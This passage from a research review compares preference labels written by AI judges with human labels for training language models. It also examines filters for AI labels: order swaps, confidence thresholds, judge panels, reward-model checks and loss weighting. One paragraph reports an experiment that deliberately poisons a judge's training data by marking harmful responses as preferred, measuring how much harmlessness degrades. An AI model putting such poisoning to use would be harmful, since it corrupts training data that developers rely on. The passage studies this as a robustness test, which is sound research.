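The researchers trained a reward model and then a policy on each set. Crowdworkers compared the policies' answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions.

| Labels | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 50% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Pool of AI judges, a quarter flipped | 43% |

Training on GPT-4's labels raised the starting model's win rate by 6 points, and training on human labels raised it by 11. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 5-point gap is roughly twice its own standard error. With only one training run per label set, this suggests that the human labels were better but isn't conclusive.

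Low agreement can't easily explain the gap, because the AI judges matched the majority of three crowdworkers about 65% of the time, and a fourth crowdworker did so 66% of the time. Inconsistency can't explain it either, because GPT-4's labels varied less than people's did (0.1 against 0.35 on the study's measure of variability). The remaining explanation is a systematic difference between GPT-4's labels and the crowdworkers'.

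Dubois and colleagues also used a small pool of 16 crowdworkers both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the policies. The human-label policy could therefore learn its evaluators' tastes, including a liking for longer answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the human labels came from older datasets, so the evaluators were presumably different people. This difference could explain why one study found a gap and the other didn't, though the models, the tasks and the number of pairs differed as well. Whether the advantage is unfair depends on the purpose, since a developer who wants to please a particular group of users would want their tastes in the training data.

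The policy trained on the noisy labels did 7 points worse than the one trained on GPT-4's labels, and no better than the starting model. With only 10,000 pairs, the random errors apparently did not average out. Switching from one judge to a pool of 13 may also explain part of the gap.

AlpacaFarm also shows that an evaluation can be misleading when the judge that labelled the training data also evaluates the result. One method it tested, best-of-1024, generates 1,024 answers and returns the one with the highest reward. When GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the results, best-of-1024 looked much better than reinforcement learning. With human labels and human evaluators, best-of-1024 did worse, scoring 50.7% against 55.1% for reinforcement learning.

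### Preferred answers that are wrong more often

Problems with AI labels may not show up even in human win rates. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent, 2024) trained a policy on unfiltered ChatGPT labels for 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English. Human evaluators preferred its answers to the starting model's more often than the reverse. But the share of answers they rated satisfactory was 4.58 percentage points lower than the starting model's, or 11 of the 240 test prompts. The style had improved, but some answers had become less correct.

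Label accuracy varied in a way that fits this result. When checked against human evaluators, ChatGPT's labels were right 78% of the time on open questions, 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 50%. ChatGPT tended to favour the more detailed and attractive answer whether or not it was correct. When Li and colleagues gave it the correct answers for labelling, accuracy rose to about 80% on mathematics and multiple choice, and the satisfaction rate ended 2.08 points above the starting model's.

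The study included no policy trained on human labels, so it doesn't show whether human labels would have avoided the decline. Its judge was GPT-3.5, and current models are far better at mathematics. The broader risk remains wherever a judge can't identify the right answer, and evaluators without expertise may not notice the problem either. None of these experiments covers medicine or law, where Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard.

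### What the starting model contributes

Gains over a starting model depend on how good that model was. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) argues that weak starting models had made AI labels look more valuable than they were.

Sharma and colleagues examined a recipe that was common in open models at the time. Developers fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained it further on preference labels from GPT-4. The second step usually helped a lot, by more than 10 points of win rate in many cases, but it also introduced a stronger model. To separate the effects, the team skipped the preference labels and fine-tuned on answers written by GPT-4. For every base model they tried, this matched or beat the two-step recipe. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers and labelled the pairs, the labels added little or nothing.

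The result is surprising because the evaluation favoured the preference labels. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and evaluated the policies with the same prompt, so the two-step recipe trained directly for what the test measured. The researchers suggest that the pairs contained too few excellent answers. A label can only show which of two answers is better, so if both are mediocre, the policy has no excellent answer to learn from.

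No experiment in the paper used human labels, and Sharma and colleagues warn against assuming that the result also applies to them. People may find it tiring to write a long, thorough answer but easy to recognise one, so their labels can add something that their written answers lack. A strong language model can write long answers without this difficulty.

The paper therefore doesn't overturn the near-tie in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where both policies had the same starting model. But the 71% and 73% win rates measure improvement over one rather weak model, and both kinds of label might improve a stronger one much less. The strength of the judge probably doesn't fully explain the gains on summaries, because labels from PaLM 2 XS, a judge no larger than the policy, gave a 68% win rate.

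### Why comparing datasets doesn't isolate the label

Training one model on a human-labelled dataset and another on an AI-labelled dataset is much easier than labelling the same pairs twice. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), for instance, compared two training methods across a wide variety of preference datasets. Comparisons like this can help a developer choose a dataset, but they can't show whether the labels caused the difference between the models.

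*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how wrong such a reading could be. This team, which is not the one that ran the PaLM 2 experiments, used DPO to train Llama 3 8B separately on part of UltraFeedback, labelled by GPT-4, and on Preference-Dissection, labelled by people. On MT-Bench, the policy trained on GPT-4's labels had a 49.4% win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 30.6% for the policy trained on human labels and 27.8% for the starting model.

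The policy trained on GPT-4's labels came out 19 points ahead of the one trained on human labels, but any of several other factors could have produced much of that gap. The UltraFeedback portion had 19,579 instructions with four responses each, while Preference-Dissection had 5,240 pairs. The two datasets also took their instructions from different sources and their responses from different models. GPT-4o judged the results, and it may share some of GPT-4's preferences.

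An experiment in the same paper changed only the labels. Lee, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each instruction in Preference-Dissection, then scored the two existing responses by how similar they were in meaning to that answer. The higher-scoring response matched the human choice on about 68% of pairs. The researchers took the other 32%, about 1,700 pairs, and trained one policy on the human labels and another on the labels based on the similarity scores. The two sets of labels are exact opposites on these pairs.

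| Training data | MT-Bench win rate | Evol-Instruct win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.8% | 23.4% |
| Disputed pairs, human labels | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Disputed pairs, AI-score labels | 31.9% | 25.7% |
| Undisputed pairs | 27.2% | 25.0% |

Training on the AI-score labels gave scores 3.8 points higher on MT-Bench and 2.1 points higher on Evol-Instruct, a benchmark with instructions of varying difficulty. Even with every label reversed, the difference is much smaller than the 19-point difference between the datasets.

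This is weak evidence that the human labels were wrong. GPT-4o both wrote the answers that defined the AI scores and judged the policies, so labels that reward similarity to its answers should do well whatever people would have said. Also, the policy trained on the undisputed pairs did no better on MT-Bench than the starting model, even though there were about twice as many of these pairs and their labels should be the most reliable. With so little data, differences on the benchmark may be mostly chance. A panel of people comparing the two policies trained on disputed pairs would be a much better test.

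### Comparisons from 2026

There is less recent evidence than the popularity of AI labels would suggest. In their 2026 review, Liu and colleagues still cite the PaLM 2 experiments as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that Tao and Li (2025) found labels from a small fine-tuned model sometimes matched or beat human ones.

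Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, used both human and AI labels for the same pairs, but the AI labels came from an unusual judge, a linear probe. They trained this very simple classifier on 500 human labels to predict human preferences from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a response. The probe then labelled up to 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and matched the human labels 57–62% of the time. Five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters did worse with ordinary prompting, all scoring close to the 50% expected from guessing.

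With DPO, training on human labels clearly produced better policies. Across five models, an AI evaluator preferred the policy trained on 50,000 human labels in 61–67% of comparisons and the one trained on the probe's labels in 17–34%; the rest were ties. So AI labels do produce a large gap when they are poor enough.

The researchers also used IPO, a variant of DPO designed to avoid overfitting. With IPO, the probe's labels beat the human ones for three of the five models, and a small human evaluation also favoured them. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels, but their control experiment suggests that IPO in this set-up was not responding sensibly to the labels. Policies trained with IPO on completely random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels in 12 of 15 comparisons across three datasets. Beating the human-label policy under IPO is therefore weak evidence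 of the quality of the probe's labels, and the DPO results are more informative.

The study also looked at PRISM, whose annotators come from many countries. In a model without alignment training, activations for preferred and rejected responses differed on average. In the aligned version, most or all of that difference had disappeared, although alignment had strengthened it on standard datasets. This suggests that aligned models may be poor judges for groups whose preferences differ from those in their training data. In a follow-up test on PRISM, policies trained on the probe's labels usually matched or beat those trained on all the human labels. But the test measured similarity to the response the original annotator had preferred, and no one from the groups concerned judged the results.

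### What developers use

Developers of open models began training with AI feedback while this question was unsettled. Sharma and colleagues list several such models from 2023, and in 2026 Galatolo and Beloucif count UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, among the standard datasets for this kind of research.

Li and colleagues paid about 0.32 yuan for ChatGPT's labels on a prompt with nine responses. Human labels would have cost an estimated 150 yuan, nearly 500 times as much, so they would have to be much better to be worth buying in bulk.

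## How filters decide which AI labels to keep

AI labels are cheap enough that a developer can afford to discard many of them. Choosing which ones to discard is hard, because identifying the wrong labels for certain would require people to check them. Filters therefore rely on indirect signs of error, such as when the AI judge gives a different answer on seeing the same pair again.

### Swapping the order

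The simplest filter uses two verdicts on each pair, one for each order of the responses. If the same response wins both times, the filter keeps the pair and labels that response the winner. Otherwise it drops the pair. In the earlier example, summary A won only when it came first. Averaging still gave it a 60% label, but this filter drops the pair.

Suppose a filter keeps a label only when the judge prefers the same response in both presentation orders. If the judge is right 80% of the time and its errors in the two orders are independent, it is right twice on 64% of pairs and wrong twice on 4%. The filter then keeps 68% of the pairs, and about 94% of their labels (64/68) are right. This accuracy depends on the errors being independent. Confident wording or another feature of a response can mislead the judge in both orders, and the filter then keeps the wrong label. The filter also keeps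 half the labels from a judge that guesses at random.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, found that judges gave the same verdict in both response orders on 62–70% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studied panels of judges from different model families, found that swapping the order changed the winner 55.4% of the time. Qwen models gave many more stable verdicts than Gemma models, so keeping only the stable verdicts from such a panel also shifts the labels towards Qwen's preferences.

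The swap-test filter deals with position bias. *CriterAlign* (2026) had a judge compare pieces of code one criterion at a time. Before filtering, position A won 44.4% of the verdicts and position B won 31.5%. Among the verdicts that passed the swap test, the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%. The filter discarded between a quarter and a third of all verdicts (the paper's counts don't quite agree).

### A threshold on confidence

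A confidence filter keeps a pair of responses if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold, $\lambda$. The confidence is the larger of the two probabilities that the judge gives to the responses. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the filter keeps a pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 but discards one with 0.6 and 0.4.

Filtering directly on a model's confidence in its labels doesn't work well. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) wanted labels for Reddit summaries that agreed with people at least 90% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo was at least 90% confident on 89.6% of the pairs, but keeping just those pairs met the target in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

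Asking the judge to state its confidence in words or numbers is worse still. For a random pair of one correct and one wrong label, GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence was higher for the correct one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its token probabilities were higher for the correct one 64% of the time on chatbot answers and 73% on summaries.

Jung and colleagues got 72% and 76% with a method they call simulated annotators. They prompted the judge five times, each time with five example labels from a different human annotator, and averaged the probabilities. If the five prompts lead to different labels, the average moves towards 0.5 and confidence falls.

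The procedure uses 500 human-labelled pairs to choose the threshold $\lambda$, starting with a very strict value and relaxing it step by step. At each step it calculates the highest plausible rate of disagreement with people, given how few pairs the estimate is based on, and it stops before that rate exceeds the allowed limit. With three judges of increasing strength, the method kept 55.7% of the summary pairs and met the target of 90% agreement in 90.8% of splits.

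*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) replaces simulated annotators with a trained confidence estimator. On four datasets, the estimator met an 85% target more reliably than the simulated annotators did. Both methods were designed to evaluate models, but a developer could use their thresholds to select training labels.

### Label accuracy against kept fraction

A curve shows what a confidence filter can achieve. Sort the $N$ pairs from most to least confident, and for each kept fraction $f$ compute

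$$A(f) = \frac{\text{correct labels among the } fN \text{ most confident}}{fN}$$

A confidence filter keeps the fraction $f$ of pairs on which the judge is most confident. At $f = 1$, accuracy on the kept pairs equals the judge's overall accuracy. If accuracy rises as $f$ falls, confidence helps identify which labels are right. If accuracy stays flat, the filter does no better than dropping pairs at random.

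Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs and gets 75% right. If its labels are sorted into fifths from most to least confident, the fifths are 95%, 86%, 76%, 65% and 53% correct. These invented figures give the following curve.

| Kept fraction | Pairs kept | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 75.0% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 6,440 | 1,560 | 80.5% |
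| 60% | 6,000 | 5,140 | 860 | 85.7% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 3,620 | 380 | 90.5% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 95.0% |

Keeping 4,000 pairs removes 2,120 of the 2,500 wrong labels, but it also removes 3,880 correct ones, so most of the labels this filter discards are correct. Whether the filtering is worthwhile depends on how many pairs the developer starts with.

Measured agreement does not always rise steadily as filters get stricter. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used a panel's votes to predict the winners of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of something on its users. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.14 on all tests to 0.29 on the 49% with the clearest votes. Stricter filters gained almost nothing, with a kappa of 0.30 when 38% of tests were kept and 0.27 when only the 25% with unanimous votes were kept. The margins of error are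 around 0.2 or more, so the final dip may be due to chance.

Using other AI judges to decide which labels are correct makes the labels look more accurate than they would if people decided. The three judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) typically agreed with each other about 80% of the time and with people about 70%.

### Agreement among judges

Filters can also use votes to estimate confidence in a label. The developer collects several verdicts on each pair, either by sampling one judge repeatedly or by asking different judges, and keeps the pairs on which enough verdicts agree. Repeated sampling only detects inconsistent verdicts, so it misses any mistake the judge makes every time.

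Different judges ought to catch each other's mistakes, but only if they make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the overlap in the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

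$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes. On 1,000 preference pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, the figure was 1.99. Adding judges barely helps, because at a correlation of 0.391 even an infinite panel would be worth only 2.6 votes. Having the judges reason before answering raised the correlation.

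The panel was right on 90.9% of the 319 questions where all nine judges agreed, compared with 63.1% of the others. The 9.1% error rate on the unanimous questions would have been about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. On the 51 questions that every judge got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the correct answer to only 16.5% of all the questions.

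### Agreement with a reward model

A filter can also use a reward model to score both responses, keeping the pair if the labelled winner scores higher. Suppose 75 of 100 labels are correct and the reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly. If its errors are unrelated to the AI judge's, the filter keeps 60 correct labels and 5 wrong ones, so about 92% of the kept labels are correct.

Now suppose the reward model was trained on similar AI labels and repeats 15 of the judge's 25 mistakes, while still ranking 80 pairs correctly. Its rankings match 70 correct labels and 15 wrong ones, so only 82% of the kept labels are correct.

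A filter can reverse the labels that the reward model contradicts instead of discarding them, because a preference pair has only two possible winners. In the version with unrelated errors, the reward model contradicts 35 labels, of which 20 are wrong, so reversing all 35 makes 57% of them correct. Reversing helps only when more than half of the rejected labels are wrong. It would make labels rejected by the confidence filter above less accurate, since even the least confident fifth was 53% correct.

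*Skywork-Reward-V2* used two reward models to filter tens of millions of public preference pairs whose existing labels had not come from people. The first, called the gold reward model, was trained only on human-verified pairs, although here it selects training data rather than evaluating policies. The second, called the best reward model, was trained on labels from AI judges, and the researchers chose it for its accuracy on the human-verified pairs.

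The filter keeps a pair only if its label agrees with the gold model and with either the best model or a group of AI judges. The judges are needed only if the best model contradicts the label, and their prompt includes similar pairs with human labels as examples. Around 5 million pairs passed without any new labelling. Over the whole project, the researchers kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. They also trained an experimental reward model by adding pairs from the discarded 14 million, with their labels reversed, to the training data.

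Without the gold model, the filter would rely on AI models to check labels from other AI models. But when the gold model ranks a pair wrongly, the filter rejects the correct label, from which a new reward model could have learned something the gold model had not.

### The size of the reward difference

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, also start with a reward model but look at the size of the difference between its two scores:

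$$d = |r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)|$$

They train an initial reward model on all the pairs, compute $d$ for each one, sort the pairs and keep those with the largest differences. Their reasoning starts from the fact that a single label treats a 55–45 preference as if it were certain. This creates a gap between the loss used in training and the loss that the true preference probabilities would give. They derive its average squared size as

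$$\big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (\mathbb{E}[p] - 1)^2\big] \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[d^2\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability that people prefer the labelled winner, $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over pairs. Lin and colleagues conclude that differences should be large, which brings $p$ close to 1, and consistent, which keeps its variance low. The argument is not airtight, since the last factor grows with the very differences that the filter selects for.

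GPT-4 judged 512 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs where the reward model's scores for the two responses were closest, GPT-4's verdicts matched the dataset's human labels less than half the time. In the fifth where the scores were furthest apart, its verdicts matched 83% of the time, and it gave the same verdict all 12 times on more of the pairs. The reward model had trained on these same pairs, so some of the large score differences may reflect labels it had memorised.

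Because $d$ is an absolute value, it is also large when the reward model scores the labelled loser much higher than the winner, so the filter keeps the pair with its wrong label. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* filter has the opposite weakness, as it checks which response scores higher but not by how much. Subtracting the loser's score from the winner's, without taking the absolute value, would test both the direction and the size of the difference.

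### Weighting instead of cutting

Any cut-off treats a pair just above it as fully trustworthy and a pair just below it as worthless. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić avoid this in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* by keeping every pair and letting the doubtful ones count for less. Their judge is a small language model that they trained on human labels to give each response a score, so it works like a reward model. If $s_1$ is the higher score and $s_2$ the lower, the pair's weight is

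$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_1 - s_2) - 0.5\big)$$

The weight multiplies the pair's DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -C \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big)$$

A score difference of 0.2 gives $\sigma$ = 0.55 and a weight of 0.10, while a difference of 2 gives $\sigma$ = 0.88 and a weight of 0.76. At the start of training, the second pair therefore has 7.6 times as much influence on the policy as the first. Two equal scores give a weight of 0, and very large differences bring the weight close to 1.

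If the judge's probabilities are accurate, 55 of every 100 labels with a score difference of 0.2 are right and 45 are wrong. The wrong labels cancel out 45 of the right ones, leaving a surplus of 10, which matches the weight of 0.10. With a score difference of 2, the surplus is 88 − 12 = 76. But the method includes no check that the probabilities are accurate, and the judges' labels matched human ones on only 63–69% of pairs.

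The low weights in the paper's examples are sensible. A pair in which both responses were "You're welcome" got 0.03, and a pair in which both suggested ways to defraud people got 0.06. High weights are harder to interpret. When a user asked which foods curb the appetite, one response listed salads, beans and nuts, while the other recommended drinking water and exercising. The judge preferred the list with a weight of 0.9995, and it looks right, although the human annotator had chosen the other response. In another case, a user wanted to get away with not paying taxes, and the judge preferred the reply "You can download it from your browser" with a weight of 0.9999, though a policy can learn little from that example.

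### Why confident mistakes survive

Filtering or weighting labels by confidence works if wrong labels tend to have low confidence, which is often true when the errors are random. If random error shifts each of a judge's scores by up to half a point, it can reverse the order of two responses whose true scores differ by 0.2, but not of two whose true scores differ by 2. The errors therefore occur mainly in close pairs, where confidence is low.

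Confidence filters can miss random errors. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added different kinds of error to preference labels and then applied a confidence filter. The filter lowered the error rate when mistakes were more common on close pairs. When they flipped labels completely at random, as a bug in a labelling script might, the error rate stayed the same at every threshold because clear pairs were as likely to be flipped as close ones. A filter that compares each label with a reward model's ranking could catch many of these flips. The confidence values in this experiment came from the model that defined the correct answers, so filtering by a real judge's confidence would probably work less well.

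Systematic label error is a bigger problem because the bias can make the judge confident in a wrong label. For example, a judge might add 3 points to an answer for being much longer than the other one. If the short answer is better by 1 point, the judge scores the long one 2 points higher. It is then 88% confident in the wrong label, which passes a threshold of 0.8 or gets a weight of 0.76. If two equally long answers are 0.2 points apart, the correct label fails the threshold or gets a weight of 0.10.

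For example, an AI judge might label 10,000 pairs of answers. In 2,000 of them, one answer is much longer, and the judge always picks the longer one with high confidence. People prefer the longer answer in 60% of these pairs, so 800 of the labels are wrong. The judge makes random errors on 20% of the other 8,000 pairs, but on only 5% of the 2,000 in that group that it is most confident about. Of all 10,000 labels, the filter keeps the 4,000 the judge is most confident about.

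| | All pairs | Kept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Pairs with one much longer answer | 2,000 (20%) | 2,000 (50%) |
| Wrong labels that favour the longer answer | 800 (8%) | 800 (20%) |
| Other wrong labels | 1,600 (16%) | 100 (2.5%) |
| Label accuracy | 76% | 77.5% |

The filter removes 94% of the random errors and none of the length errors. Accuracy goes up slightly, but the share of labels that wrongly favor the longer answer rises from 8% to 20%. In half of the training pairs, the longer answer now always wins. Training a policy on these pairs would encourage long answers more than training it on the unfiltered labels.

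In *Who Judges Matters*, the measured bias linked to model families roughly tripled when the analysis included only pairs where the judge picked the same winner with the responses shown in either order. Much of the increase is arithmetic. The original measure counted a changed verdict as zero bias, and removing those zeros, which made up 55.4% of the pairs, would by itself multiply the average by 2.2. The same arithmetic applies to a training set, however, because the filter removes the neutral pairs and leaves the biased ones.

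Filtering doesn't always select for a bias. Jung and colleagues found almost the same ratio of answer lengths in the pairs their filter kept and the pairs it dropped, so confidence from simulated annotators apparently didn't depend on length. The labels on the kept pairs could still favour long answers, however. *PRIMEAPE* found that when people called a comparison a tie and the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. A developer can check for length bias by counting how often the longer answer wins before and after filtering, and comparing both figures with a sample of human labels.

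Weighting doesn't fully protect against errors in the judge's training data either. Afzali and colleagues deliberately marked harmful responses as preferred in part of that data. As the poisoned share rose from 5% to 20%, the rate at which the resulting policy beat its starting model on harmlessness, as scored by a gold reward model, fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with weighting and from 70.1% to 62.2% without it.

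### Losing the difficult pairs

Even a filter that removed only wrong labels would change the mix of pairs the policy learns from, because wrong labels are most common on close pairs. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each pair in a sample of chatbot answers. On the pairs their filter kept, an average of 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority, compared with 81.5% on the pairs it dropped. With so few annotators, guessing would give 69–75%, so people found the dropped pairs harder but still agreed more than they would have by chance.

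Filtering out pairs on which the AI judge has low confidence does little harm when the two responses are about equally good, since a label on such a pair is mostly noise whether it comes from a person or an AI. It does more harm when the pair is hard for the judge but clear to a person who knows the subject, such as two proofs, one of which has a subtle mistake. The filter drops both kinds of pair because the judge's confidence is low in both cases.

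The model may also learn less from the easy pairs that remain, because a pair changes the model less once the model ranks it correctly. A policy trained mainly on easy pairs could learn to avoid plainly bad responses and still be poor at choosing between two decent ones. Lin and colleagues got worse results when they kept less than about 50–60% of their pairs, which they attribute to the simplified preferences in the remaining data.

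Filtering can also shift the mix of topics. Afzali and colleagues found that the spread of confidence was noticeably different on UltraFeedback than on four other sets of pairs, so applying a single threshold to a mixed collection would keep more of some sources than of others. Lin and colleagues avoided one such shift by fixing the ratio of helpfulness pairs to harmlessness pairs before filtering.

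A light filter may do little harm. *PADMÉ* (2026), which built pairs for testing judges of AI agents, used two AI judges to remove doubtful pairs. Agreement on the labels rose, while people's average confidence in their own choices changed by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2. But the two judges removed only 36 and 10 pairs, so the study could detect only differences of about 0.2 or more between kept and removed pairs. A filter that drops 60% of a dataset has far more scope to leave only the easy pairs.

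## Experiments that set filtered AI labels against human labels

A filter can make the remaining labels more accurate without improving the policy trained on them. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) dropped every AI label that contradicted the human label on the same pair. No practical filter could do this, yet the policy did not improve.

### A perfect filter that gained nothing

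Tao and Li used OPT-125M, a Meta model with only 125 million parameters, as their AI judge. They trained it on part of the human labels in HH-RLHF and had it label the remaining pairs. They then used DPO to train one copy of a larger model, OPT-1.3B, on those AI labels and a second copy on the human labels for the same pairs. A gold reward model scored both copies' answers on a scale with no natural unit.

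The judge agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, but the policy trained on its labels scored 4.84, compared with 4.63 for the policy trained on human labels. Over five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67. The scores varied enough between splits that this is close to a tie, so there was no clear gap for a filter to close.

The filtering results are still informative because Tao and Li ran the same filter on random errors. They flipped 39.4% of the human labels at random to match the error rate of the AI labels.

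| Labels | All pairs | Only pairs that match the human label | Only pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 4.84 | 4.78 | 4.01 |
| Human labels, 39.4% flipped at random | 3.91 | 4.57 | 1.53 |

The perfect filter raised the score by 0.66 when the label errors were random, but lowered it by 0.06 when the errors came from the AI judge. Even the policy trained only on the judge's "wrong" labels scored far higher than the 2.23 that OPT-1.3B scored before any fine-tuning.

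This seems to be because the judge mostly disagreed with annotators on close pairs, where either label does little harm. When the judge and annotator disagreed, the gold reward model scored the judge's choice higher 44.3% of the time. In one such pair, a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The annotator chose a response that only asked whether the user meant nutrients, and the judge chose one that named kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage.

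This seems to conflict with Wu's finding that swapped labels do more damage on close pairs than on clear ones. But Wu counted how often a reward model changed its choice between two responses, and many close choices can change without making a policy's answers noticeably worse.

Raising agreement with human labels from 60.6% to 100% brought no improvement in these experiments. If these results hold more widely, such agreement is a poor target for a filter.

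### The most confident 30% of AI labels

Afzali and colleagues built on this work in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, using a filter that needs no human labels for the pairs it sorts. They started with 70,781 pairs from HH-RLHF, about half on harmlessness and half on helpfulness, and trained a small judge on the human labels for 30% of them. The judge then labelled the other 49,500 or so pairs. They kept the 30% with the largest difference between the judge's scores for the two responses and trained a policy on them with DPO.

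The policy trained on filtered AI labels learned from about 14,900 pairs, while the policy it was compared with learned from human labels on all 70,781. The researchers also ran the experiment separately on the harmlessness and helpfulness pairs. They used two model families, with OPT-125M labelling data for OPT-1.3B and Qwen2.5-0.5B labelling data for Qwen2.5-7B.

The main measure is the policy's win rate, as scored by a gold reward model, against a starting model not yet trained on preference pairs. The table combines results that the paper reports separately. Its last column shows the results of training on all the AI labels but giving the doubtful ones less weight.

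| Policy and pairs | All human labels | All AI labels | Top 30% of AI labels | Weighted AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, harmlessness | 69.2% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| OPT-1.3B, helpfulness | 70.2% | 66.8% | 70.1% | 72.7% |
| OPT-1.3B, both | 71.9% | 65.9% | 67.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 65.7% | 66.9% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 58.5% | 52.3% | 58.7% | 70.8% |
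| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 72.7% | 63.2% | 71.3% | 75.2% |

The filtered AI labels beat the full set of AI labels in all six rows, by 1.8 to 8.1 points. Compared with the full set of human labels, they were 3 to 5 points ahead on harmlessness, level on helpfulness, and behind on the combined pairs, by 4.2 points for OPT and 1.4 for Qwen. Averaged over the six rows, the filtered AI labels scored 68.5% and the human labels 68.0%.

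In four rows, human labels beat unfiltered AI labels by more than 3 points, a gap large enough to make it worth calculating how much of it filtering closed. For OPT, filtering closed 97% of the gap on helpfulness and 30% on the combined pairs. For Qwen, it closed 103% and 85%, respectively. On harmlessness, there was little or no gap before filtering, much as in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

Afzali and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the confident subset gives "substantially better performance" than full human labels. The claim rests on a separate set of human-label results in an appendix, where the top 30% of AI labels wins all six comparisons by 3.3 to 9.5 points. Those human-label results are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. On the combined pairs, the human-label policies in the appendix score 64.4% (OPT) and 61.8% (Qwen). Elsewhere in the paper, policies of the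 same sizes, trained on human labels for the same 70% of pairs, score 71.5% and 71.1%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Against the higher figures, the filtered labels lose by 3.8 points for OPT and are level for Qwen, so rough parity is the safer reading.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with a random subset of the AI labels. All the policies trained for five passes over their data, so some of the filter's gain could come from training on fewer pairs rather than on better ones. Most of the gain came only when the kept fraction fell from 50% to 30%, after earlier cuts had already removed the least confident labels, which are the most likely to be wrong. This suggests that removing wrong labels was not the main benefit.

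### Weighting did better than filtering

The weighted AI labels beat the top 30% in all six rows and the full set of human labels in five. They also beat human labels in both comparisons on Reddit summaries, by 59.5% to 54.2% for OPT and 64.4% to 63.4% for Qwen, for a total of seven wins out of eight.

The weighting comparison is also cleaner than the filtering one, because the weighted and unweighted policies learned from the same pairs with the same labels, and only the weights on the pairs differed. Weighting added between 4 and 18.5 points.

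The largest of those gains, for Qwen on helpfulness, looks odd. Afzali and colleagues also tried other weighting formulas, including one whose weights run only from 0.5 to 1, so that a toss-up label still counts half as much as a certain one. Even this mild weighting raised the result from 52.3% to 67.8%. Either the unweighted run went badly, or the weights helped for some reason other than separating good labels from bad, perhaps by making the whole loss smaller. The Qwen helpfulness comparison also shows the largest advantage over human labels, 12.3 points. Without it, the average advantage of weighted AI labels over human labels falls from 4.0 points across eight comparisons to 2.8 across the other seven.

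The researchers also compared weighted AI labels with human labels on equal numbers of pairs, using policies of several sizes. The AI labels did better in 14 of 16 comparisons, but for the Qwen models their lead shrank steadily as the policy grew.

| Policy | Lead on dialogue (points) | Lead on summaries (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 3.2 |
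| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Some shrinkage is expected, since a larger starting model is harder to improve on. The OPT models showed no such steady trend on dialogue. But the method was tested on policies of up to 14 billion parameters, and its lead may not be the same on the far larger models that companies deploy.

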